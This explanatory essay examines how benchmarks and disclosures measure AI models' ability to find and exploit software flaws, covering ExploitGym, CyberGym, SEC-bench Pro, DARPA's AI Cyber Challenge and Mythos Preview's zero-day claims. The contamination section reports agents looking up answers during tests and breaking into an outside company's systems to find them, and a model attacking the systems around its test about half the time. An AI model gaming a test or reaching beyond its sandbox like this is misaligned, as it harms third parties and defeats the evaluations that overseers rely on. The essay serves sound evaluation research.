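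An agent that finds a flaw other than the assigned one has arguably shown more skill than the task required, and Wang and colleagues call this an important sign of capability. They leave these cases out of the main score because a controlled comparison needs every model to face the same problem, and old software often has easier flaws than the assigned one, some of which the agent may already know. The means premise therefore has two parts, that the agent used the assigned flaw and that it relied on hacking ability, and one can hold without the other. An agent that discovers and exploits a different flaw has hacking ability but didn't use the route under test, while one that remembers a published exploit may have little ability beyond memory.

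The judge adds a new source of error. Wang and colleagues had two experts label 59 successful attempts and compared their labels with the verdicts of two AI judges, leaving out one attempt that neither expert could classify. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58 remaining attempts. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56, and in the other two it wrongly accepted an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Both judges assessed most of the benchmark's runs, with a person settling disagreements, but only the Claude judge assessed the runs of Mythos Preview.

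The experts rejected 28 of the 58 attempts, and the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of those 28, or about 7%. At that rate, roughly 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes. Two errors are too few for a firm estimate, but the judge would have to be far less accurate to change the overall conclusion.

Lee and Brumley object to AI judges on other grounds. Their own grader always gives the same verdict when the submission and random numbers are the same, while an AI judge may not. This matters if developers use the test to train models, because a model learns less from a noisy reward. They also argue that a model can capture a flag through a feature that exists only in a debugging version of the software, which is a much smaller achievement than controlling a released browser. But however consistent it is, a grader that checks only effects will accept an exploit that uses the wrong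 flaw. ExploitGym checks whether the exploit uses the intended flaw, which ExploitBench does not, though ExploitGym's check is less predictable.

Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. Astra's score was 100% on ExploitBench, and the gap is more likely to come from ExploitGym agents being unable to substitute another flaw, and from some assigned flaws being impossible to exploit, than from tougher targets. ExploitBench leaves V8's defenses on throughout, whereas the standard defenses were off in the main ExploitGym runs by Wang and colleagues. With the defenses on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task, so nobody knows the highest possible score on ExploitGym.

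### Tests that reward crashes

Some well-known security tests require only a proof of concept. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets the code and a written description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that reproduces it. In 2025 the best agents succeeded about 20% of the time. By June 2026 scores had risen to 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, and 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

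CyberGym scores measure how often a model can trigger a known flaw, which is far easier than exploiting it. Neowin reports that the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym and 26% on ExploitGym, although many of ExploitGym's flaws come from CyberGym. Quoting the CyberGym score as a rate of successful attacks would overstate the model's ability about threefold.

A crash is less reliable than it seems, even as a test of whether an agent can trigger a flaw. CyberGym's grader accepts an input if it crashes the program before the patch but not after. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule against two others. (Hwiwon Lee, the first author, did not design ExploitBench.) Its benchmark has 344 known flaws in V8, in Firefox's JavaScript engine SpiderMonkey and in the Linux kernel. The agent learns which source files to examine, what kind of flaw to look for and what error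 to expect. It then has 90 minutes to find the flaw and produce an input that triggers it.

The first rule accepts any crash of the flawed version, and the second is the before-and-after rule. The third, which Lee and colleagues designed, runs the input on the flawed version, the patched version and the latest version, and has an AI judge decide from the results whether the crash came from the intended flaw. To find the right answers, the researchers checked by hand every input the judge clearly accepted and every rejected input that caused a crash. The table shows how the rules performed on GPT-5.5's Linux runs, in which the model actually triggered 106 of the 137 flaws.

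| Rule | Flaws credited | Wrongly credited | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 116 | 10 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, not after | 52 | 2 | 56 |
| AI judge with three versions | 102 | 3 | 7 |

The before-and-after rule removed most of the false successes but also more than half of the real ones. Across all models and targets, it discarded 204 of 464. One reason is that a patch may fix the reported flaw but leave a closely related one, so a valid input still crashes the patched program. CyberGym found 18 patches that had not fully fixed the problem. The rule also treated the flaw as still present when the patched program ended with an error code instead of crashing, or when the test equipment failed.

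A bad grader can also make the gap between models look smaller than it is. On V8, GPT-5.5 actually triggered 49 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 triggered 23. The any-crash rule counted 58 and 42, which inflated the weaker model's score more. The before-and-after rule counted 18 and 17, which almost erased the difference.

Lee and colleagues calculate that 99.1% of the successes their judge credited were real, and that it found 97.2% of the real ones. The judge made no errors on the two browser engines. However, OpenAI found that the public version of the grader could not reliably trace a crash in those engines to its cause, which limited how accurate any score could be. The two findings may not conflict directly, because OpenAI used the May 2026 version of the benchmark, which had 183 flaws, and tested newer models, whose inputs may have been harder to classify. OpenAI did not publish a comparable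 error rate.

OpenAI addressed this by having a second agent review the first one's work and repair the source files suspected of containing the flaw. If the input still caused the crash after the repair, the cause was somewhere else. This tests cause better than judging from error messages, because it changes the suspected cause and observes what happens. It still relies on an AI system to make the right repair. With the new grader, Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.1%.

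Another problem with SEC-bench Pro's early Linux runs was that the grader ran every input with root access. Many of the flaws matter because a user without root access can reach them. When Lee and colleagues reran GPT-5.5's 73 successes on these flaws as an ordinary user, 49 no longer worked. After they changed the grader and ran the test again, the model succeeded as an ordinary user on 78 of 98. GPT-5.5 could therefore succeed on most of these flaws without root access, but it had taken the easier route in the early runs because the test allowed it.

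### Answers within the model's reach

A test is contaminated if its problems or answers were in the model's training data or if the model could find them during the test. The second kind is simpler to prevent. In early runs of SEC-bench Pro, agents had internet access, and GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks. Lee and colleagues found in the records that agents had looked up the exact patch for a flaw and, in one case, downloaded the original input that triggered it. In the final runs, without internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 106. The researchers had also tightened the grading by then, so the drop of 16 tasks doesn't isolate the effect of internet access.

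According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), AI agents in an OpenAI run of ExploitGym broke into an outside company's systems to look for the test's answers. For its later tests of Astra, OpenAI used a new version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline. It also turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a separate test of whether a model would attack the systems around the test instead of its assigned target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so about half the time, and Astra never did.

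These cases complicate the means premise. A model that steals the answers to a hacking test has not earned its score, but it may have shown more hacking ability than the test was designed to measure. An examiner deciding whether a model is dangerous would be wrong to discard the record of the attempt along with the worthless score, because how the model got the score is part of the evidence.

Contamination through training data is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the record unless the model's output mentions the memorized material. The benchmark's instructions tell models to disregard any prior knowledge of a flaw, but nobody can enforce this. *ExploitBench* reports that agents seemed to draw on general techniques, as a human expert would, rather than repeat known exploits word for word, but it does not claim to have ruled out memorization. The random challenges stop an agent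 that repeats a memorized exploit unchanged, but one that has memorized a method and can adapt it to new memory addresses will still pass.

A test can avoid this problem by using material that did not exist or was unpublished when the model was trained. SRE-Bench does this with 19 privately written programs. Sandbox Bench, one of OpenAI's internal tests, has 22 CTF-style targets. All but one of the flaws in them were unknown to the software's maintainers, so a flag here is better evidence of ability than one in an ordinary CTF. OpenAI reports that Astra captured the flag on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

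OpenAI responded to the doubts about ExploitBench mainly with a new version containing 20 serious V8 flaws, disclosed between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. The agent has to run its own code in V8 and in official releases of Chrome. OpenAI found that Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. It attributes part of Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and says Sol reached 11.5% in similar runs with fewer limits.

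Differences in difficulty, rather than memory, may explain some or all of the gap between 100% and 39%. The new flaws come from more recent versions of V8, and the targets include complete releases of Chrome. Some of the flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all, so 100% may be impossible. The set also contains only 20 flaws. If they are like a random sample of recent ones, the standard error of Astra's score is about 11 percentage points, and its success rate on flaws of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. To separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty, OpenAI would need old and new flaws that were equally hard, and nobody has a good way to match them.

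The new set does show that Astra can write exploits for flaws it has never read about, and that it does so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. These were again not the flaws OpenAI had assigned, but this time Astra could not have remembered them. A handful of successes like these is stronger evidence that a model has reached a threshold than a perfect score on old flaws, though all of them began with a description of a flaw that someone else had found. OpenAI left the search for unknown flaws in hardened software to separate tests led by experts.

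The advantage of using new flaws is temporary. As the reports, patches and exploits for the 20 flaws spread online, they will enter the training data of later models. A high score on the set will then raise the same doubts as Astra's 100%.

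## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, with planted flaws, real flaws and patches

An examiner who needs flaws that no model has read about can also create them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, organizers planted new flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs, and AI systems competed to find and fix them. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the competition with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Because the organizers knew where they had put the flaws, they could count the ones that no system found, which nobody can do with flaws that programmers leave in software by accident.

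Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in 2025. Each built a "cyber reasoning system", which combines language models with older tools for testing software. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the systems' code and the organizers' records. They include members of the winning team and two other finalist teams, and staff of the company that organized the competition. This gave them unusually good access, but they were not independent.

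In the final, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems used models available by mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which were much weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview or Astra. They faced 48 scored challenges based on 24 C or Java programs of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 of the challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the program, and a system had 12 hours to look. In the other 32, it had six hours and only had to deal with flaws that a recent code change had introduced or exposed. The organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modeling them on old published ones, so that a system could not just recall the answer.

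### Four kinds of submission

A system could submit a proof of concept, a patch, an assessment of someone else's vulnerability report, or a bundle that linked several of these. The table summarizes the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

| Submission | Points | What the organizers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | 1 to 2 | The input reliably crashes the program |
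| Patch | 3 to 6 | The patched program builds, passes its functional tests and no longer crashes on any known input that triggers the flaw |
| Assessment | 0.5 to 1 | The system judged correctly whether the report describes a real flaw |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | The linked items all concern the same flaw, and any patch among them fixes it |

Points for the first three fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a correct patch earned 6 points at the start, 4.5 halfway through and 3 at the end. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof of concept because it saves a program's developers more work.

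The organizers tested a proof of concept by feeding it to a harness, a small program that passes data to one part of the software, and watching for a crash. By default they ran each input 100 times, and the number of runs could change the result. One planted flaw in systemd, a program that manages Linux machines, caused a crash only on the second run, so competing systems that tried their inputs once threw away valid ones.

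The assessments tested whether a system could recognize a false alarm. Exploits can't show that a report is false, because failing to trigger a reported flaw does not prove that the flaw doesn't exist. The organizers could grade the answers only because they had prepared the 13 reports, eight true and five false. Among teams that assessed all 13, the two best scores were 10 and 9, hardly better than the 8 a system would have scored by calling every report true.

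A correct bundle earned additional points equal to half the combined value of its proof of concept and patch, plus up to 3 points for linking them to a report. An incorrect bundle lost as many points as it would have gained if correct. A system that did everything correctly and immediately for a single flaw could therefore earn 2 + 6 + 1 + 7 = 16 points.

To discourage guessing, DARPA multiplied each challenge score by 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. This penalty was lenient. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, while one that was right half the time lost 6% and one that was right a quarter of the time lost 32%. Repeated proofs of concept for the same flaw did not count against accuracy.

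### The results and their denominators

Together the seven teams found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and wrote 11 patches for real flaws.

The teams found 54 planted flaws. Andrew Carney, the program's manager, first gave the total as 70 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which put the share found at 77%. DARPA later reviewed the count and lowered it to 63, which raised the share to 86%. The corrected announcement still contains two mistakes. It refers to "63 challenges", but 63 is the number of planted flaws. It also gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched, but they patched 43, which is 80% of the flaws they found and 68%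 of all those planted.

DARPA did not explain why the total changed, but the cause is probably five challenges that went unscored because they had no harness. Zhang and colleagues count 48 challenges and 24 programs, while Carney listed 53 and 28. The five unscored challenges account for the difference, adding only four programs because one used OpenSSL, which was also in a scored challenge. If Carney's 70 flaws also covered all 53 challenges, the missing seven were in the unscored ones, and 63 is the fairer denominator because teams could not earn points on those seven.

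Nearly 40 systems had competed in the semifinal a year earlier, on five programs that included the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one real flaw, in the database program SQLite3.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
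| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Most of the increase in patches came from finding more flaws. If the teams in the final had patched the same share of the flaws they found as in the semifinal, they would have patched about 37, only six fewer than they did. The comparison doesn't measure progress in AI alone, because the programs, budgets and rules also changed. In the semifinal, for instance, a system could earn points for a patch only if it had its own proof of concept for the flaw, which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them.

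The totals also combine the results of seven systems, and no single system did as well. Zhang and colleagues' data imply that Team Atlanta, the winner, submitted valid proofs of concept for 43 distinct flaws. Even if all 43 were planted, the team would have found only 68% of the planted flaws.

DARPA's average cost of about $152 per successful task, which could be any of the four kinds of submission, makes the work look cheaper than it was. The teams spent $359,000 in total, according to Carney, so the average implies about 2,360 successes, which must include many duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, submitted more than 1,200 proofs of concept for a single flaw. The figures in Zhang and colleagues imply about 430 successes after duplicates are removed, at more than $800 each. Dividing the total cost by the 43 planted flaws that the teams patched gives about $8,300 per flaw, though the total includes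 seven teams' work on the same flaws and their search for real ones.

The 45-minute average is harder to interpret because DARPA did not say when it started timing. Zhang and colleagues found that the average patch arrived 24% of the way through the time allowed, which is about 86 minutes into a six-hour challenge and almost three hours into a 12-hour one. DARPA may have measured from the moment a system found the flaw, or left out patches that failed.

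### What drove the scores

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for analyzing network traffic, which has 47 harnesses of about 21 gigabytes each. The researchers think these files, about a terabyte in all, overwhelmed the systems of Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori, which both scored little afterward. Lacrosse's system stopped working when its central computer ran out of memory. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs of concept but came sixth, because it lost most of its points for patches to a bug in its submission software.

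Strategy also affected the rankings. Only about 20 of the 63 patches that counted toward Theori's accuracy were correct, and the resulting 16.3-point penalty dropped the team from second place to third.

To separate difficulty from reliability, Zhang and colleagues tried to find the same 63 flaws by fuzzing. This technique, which is much older than language models, runs a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs until one causes a crash. Under laboratory conditions, fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. Of the 54 flaws the teams found, fuzzing also found 32 and missed 22. The 22 it missed are better evidence of what language models added. Some required an input in a complicated format, such as a valid spreadsheet, which random changes almost never produce but a model can work out from the source code. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had the advantage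 of being told which recent change to examine.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a team using ordinary techniques could have finished in the top three if its system had run reliably. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to hacking ability. Although a high score required some skill, a team could score low because its disk filled up just as easily as because its model was weak. This is a problem for the failure premise.

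### Why a patch is harder to verify than an exploit

A single run can prove that an exploit works, but a patch is correct only if no input can still reach the flaw and the program handles every legitimate input as it did before. A test can show that a patch is wrong, but testing cannot prove a patch correct because there are far too many possible inputs to try. An input of 100 bytes has about 7 × 10^240 possible values. A mathematical proof could cover every input, but it would require a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do, and developers rarely write one.

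DARPA made its test of patches stricter by pooling every team's proofs of concept, the inputs that trigger a flaw. After each challenge, the organizers grouped these inputs by flaw and added their own. A patch earned points only if it stopped every crash in the group. In an example from the rules, a patch for one flaw has to pass five tests, using inputs from three teams and the organizers, while a patch for another has to pass just one because only one team has an input for it. The test is therefore weakest for flaws that few systems can find.

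Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) argues that pooling rewards patches that fix the cause of a flaw instead of blocking a single input. It also gave the teams a reason to look for ways around each other's patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that a team could use its proofs of concept to defeat rivals' patches and lower their accuracy.

The functional tests checked whether a patched program still worked, but only for behavior that someone had thought to test. DARPA also banned patches that merely hid a problem. For example, if a program releases the same piece of memory twice, a patch could prevent the crash by deleting every instruction that releases memory, but the program would then use more and more memory. Reviewers could reject such patches after the round.

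Zhang and colleagues examined how many bad patches can pass automatic checks. They gave the planted flaws to two AI agents that had not competed as finalists. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. For each flaw, both agents received an input that triggered it and a report of the crash. The researchers automatically checked whether each patched program built, no longer crashed on the input and passed its functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed.

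Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but the experts found that 20 of these patches were wrong. MultiRetrieval's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the experts found that 26 were wrong. Using the automatic checks alone would have given success rates of 84% for Claude Code and 90% for MultiRetrieval, compared with 52% and 49% after expert review, and would have wrongly ranked MultiRetrieval above Claude Code.

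Some of the wrong patches treated only the symptom. For example, when a flaw made a program loop forever, an agent might limit the number of repetitions without correcting the error that caused the loop. Other patches closed one route to the flaw and left another open. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges of pictures the wrong colors, an error that no functional test checked for. One patch to systemd created a new flaw by removing an instruction that released memory.

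Reviewing each agent's patches took a week of a person's time, while the model fees for writing them were about $120 for Claude Code and $220 for MultiRetrieval. Exploits, by contrast, take a lot of work to write and little to check. People may therefore be able to verify that an AI system has broken into a program long before they can verify that it has repaired one.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best finalists did better than these agents, since 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate. But the competition's scoring also counted patches as inaccurate if they failed to build or the team had replaced them with better ones, so those rates do not measure how many patches passed every automatic check and were still wrong. The repairs for the 43 patched flaws all passed the competition's tests, but some may be faulty in ways that only a closer review would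 reveal.

### The share of flaws missed

Since the organizers knew which flaws they had planted, they could tell that all seven systems had missed the same nine of the 63, or 14%. Fuzzing found two of the nine in the laboratory, so the teams' systems probably missed those because of technical faults. Two others were in curl and required an input that would produce the right value after several steps of encryption or encoding, where language models tend to make errors. The remaining five were in Java programs.

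We can't do the same calculation for the real flaws, because nobody knows how many those programs contained. The 18 that DARPA reported could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction. The number found is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the teams patched 12. DARPA published its figures when it announced the winners, while the organizers were still reporting the flaws to maintainers, and later analysis may have added more.

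The 86% success rate on planted flaws does not apply to real ones, because the organizers chose how hard the planted ones would be. In several C programs, they deliberately made flaws easy to trigger because they mainly wanted to test patching. A few flaws were obvious backdoors, marked with the word "flag", and a system could fix them by deleting the backdoor code. The total also depends on what counts as one flaw. Five of the 63 were nearly identical errors on different lines of a single function in shadowsocks, a program for getting around internet censorship, and some systems fixed all five with one patch.

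Planted flaws can show how often a system misses flaws, but the competition did not test what an attacker could do with the ones a system found. DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the program through a harness. Under ExploitBench's scoring, most proofs of concept would have earned credit only for triggering a flaw, not for the later steps toward control. Some planted Java flaws, such as those that let an outsider insert commands for the program to run, came closer to a real attack.

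Most of the real flaws were less dangerous. Of the 25 that Zhang and colleagues list, 14 made a Java program run out of memory or of the space it uses to track function calls. An attacker could use such a flaw to shut down a service but usually not to take it over. Only two were buffer overflows in C, the type of error that Mythos Preview exploited to take control of FreeBSD. The competition did not require anyone to try exploiting them.

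DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, tested exploitation. Its automated systems attacked programs on DECREE, an operating system built for the event, so their exploits worked against software that nobody used outside the contest. The AI Cyber Challenge used real software but required teams only to trigger crashes and fix flaws.

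## Unknown flaws found by AI in released software

The 18 real flaws found in DARPA's competition were a by-product of a search for planted ones. AI companies have since used their models to search released software for flaws. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found its first zero-day in late 2024, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Through most of 2025, people reported AI-found flaws in single or double digits, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* from IAPS, a policy research group. But in February 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, and two months later Anthropic announced thousands found by Mythos Preview.

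### From a report to an established flaw

A researcher who reports a zero-day sends the maintainers a description and usually a proof of concept. Several things must then happen before others can treat the flaw as established.

| Stage | What it establishes | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The input has the effect that the report describes | Anyone with the report and the same version of the software |
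| Confirmation | The effect is a security problem and was not already known | The maintainers |
| Severity rating | How much harm an attacker could do | The finder, outside experts and the maintainers, who may disagree |
| Public identifier | People can look up the flaw and the versions it affects | Anyone, once the record is public |
| Fix | The maintainers thought the flaw worth a change to the code | Anyone who can read the new code |

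The usual identifier for a flaw is its number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog. Some flaws never get one, because maintainers may release a fix without announcing what it was for. Running an exploit settles only the first stage, and the other stages depend on what people know and decide.

Outsiders usually have to wait to check the flaws that AI finds in released software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a convention under which finders keep the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The delay protects users, since a published exploit would help attackers before anyone could defend against it. Attackers can also learn about a flaw by comparing the code before and after a fix, and IAPS notes that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. A company deciding whether to release a model can't wait that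 long, so it has to act while outsiders have little evidence beyond its own claims.

### The April 2026 claims about Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, in important software, including every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first.

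Carlini and colleagues used a simple search procedure. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined the files, starting with the highest-rated, and could run the program to check possible flaws. Each copy reported either no flaw or a flaw with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

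Anthropic then paid security contractors to validate reports by hand before it sent them to maintainers. Across 198 reports, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and was within one level 98% of the time. Carlini and colleagues inferred that, if this agreement held for their remaining findings, those included more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But the 198 reports may not be representative, because Anthropic sent the contractors the most severe ones first.

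Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws by then, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few. For some of the others, they published a hash of an unreleased report, which is a short string computed from its contents. In practice, nobody can construct a different document with the same hash, so when Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can confirm that it is the same one Anthropic held in April. Carlini and colleagues promised to publish each report within 135 days of telling the maintainers about the flaw.

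The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, treats these hashes as a sign of confidence, because Anthropic would lose credibility if it couldn't back them up. The hashes also help readers check whether the documents were later rewritten. One was for a flaw in an unnamed program for running virtual machines, which let a guest machine write into its host's memory. Anthropic's public list now includes a flaw that fits this description in Firecracker, a program of that type. But a hash shows only that a document existed, and the flaw it describes could still be trivial or not real.

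### What others have confirmed since

Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software, from discovery to fix. By November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, and had sent 3,225 of those reports without the firms' review. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and fixed 629 flaws. As of May they had fixed 97, a figure Coopersmith (2026) relayed to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

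The 629 fixes are the most reliable of these figures because each required a maintainer to change the code. They already far exceed the handfuls of AI-found flaws reported in 2025. But the counts also include flaws found by other Claude models, so they do not show how many Mythos Preview found.

The 94.2% is harder to interpret. It includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Anthropic also prioritized findings that looked severe, so the rate may not hold for the more than 31,000 candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

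Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared the dashboard with the ledger in which Anthropic lists its hashes. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, Garrity (2026) counted only 217 entries marked as fixed, about a third of the dashboard's figure. He also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, which he takes as grounds to doubt the 94.2%. The withdrawn entries may justify that doubt, but a duplicate is still a real flaw. Duplicates cast doubt on whether the flaws were zero-days when Anthropic reported them. In an earlier analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

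Garrity could count the withdrawals because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a hash from the ledger. This prevents Anthropic from quietly dropping its mistakes. But the ledger has only 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the candidates, and outsiders can't see the rest. The date on each entry also comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the date Anthropic computed the hash.

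### Severity

Reviewers often rated Mythos Preview's findings as less serious than the model had. Anthropic reports that by May 22, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 to be high or critical, so the model had overrated about 31% of the real ones. The April sample had suggested much closer agreement. Maintainers' ratings were lower still. Among the published findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

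An exploit can't settle these disagreements, because it runs on a machine the tester set up. Maintainers ask how many people use the software with the same setup and whether a stranger could reach the faulty code. A flaw in a feature almost nobody turns on can give an attacker complete control and still threaten very few people.

In some cases the exploit is consistent with the flaw's severity rating. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that forges the certificates websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. Anthropic's dashboard lists the flaw, now fixed, as critical. No crash would reveal this kind of logic flaw, but getting the library to accept a forged certificate is clear proof of it.

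Another measure of a flaw's severity is whether attackers use it. Garrity credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs and found that attackers had used two of them. One, in the publishing software Ghost, let anyone on the internet read a site's database. The small number is weak evidence that the others are harmless, because attackers have had little time and maintainers try to fix a flaw before its details are published. But it does count against the idea that finding so many flaws would quickly lead to as many attacks.

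Anthropic wrote in May that finding flaws had become easier than verifying, disclosing and fixing them. This complicates the claim that hacking is easy to check. A machine can run an exploit in seconds, but a skilled person may need hours to decide whether the result matters and explain it to the maintainers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. On October 8 it launched OSS Scanner, a service for projects willing to check the findings themselves. It did so because it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to a quotation in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

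### Firefox and curl

Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on its own Firefox code, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic's account. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 during the tests. Mozilla classed 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl* in the Swedish trade publication etn.se. In April Mozilla fixed a total of 423 vulnerabilities, compared with a record of 31 the year before. The company had no reason to fix flaws it did not believe were real, so the Firefox flaws are the best-confirmed large set of findings from the model.

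The file-transfer tool curl gave a very different result. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got direct access to Mythos Preview, but someone with access used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that, after several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one flaw as low severity, rejected three as false positives and classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. Epoch AI instead describes the outcome as one low-severity flaw and four false positives.

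"Confirmed" was a weaker standard here than for FreeBSD because the model had rechecked each finding by rereading the source code, not by attacking the program, according to the report's note on methods. The three false positives described behavior that curl's documentation already warns about. Requiring a working exploit might not have ruled them out, because the behavior was real and the dispute was over whether curl's developers had promised anything different.

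Six months later, curl received a much larger set of reports from OSS Scanner. This time each finding came with a program or input to reproduce it. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts on the 45 reported vulnerabilities:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the reports, 91% described real defects, but only 11% described vulnerabilities. The one that was completely wrong recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but far too quick to call a bug a vulnerability. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of those curl received earlier in 2026, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity flaw.

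Garrity used an early version of these verdicts to question Anthropic's 94.2%. But the two figures describe different groups of findings. The security firms mostly reviewed findings that looked severe, while Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 curl reports low and the other medium. The curl result is a reason to doubt the many minor findings that nobody has reviewed.

Outsiders could follow the curl team's decisions as it made them. Since October 26, the project has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*), keeping only high and critical ones private. It made this change because it could not keep up with the reports. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invites anyone to dispute a verdict, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. Public reporting works for minor flaws because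 they give attackers little, but projects still have to hide the flaws that matter most for a capability threshold.

### Flaws that the model missed

Mythos Preview's May scan of curl almost certainly missed some vulnerabilities. By mid-November, the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Its October release alone fixed 22, including one that Stenberg calls "rather significant" in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Programmers may have introduced some of these after May, but they are unlikely to have introduced all 22 in five months. Someone else ran the scan, and only once, so more runs might have caught the vulnerabilities it missed.

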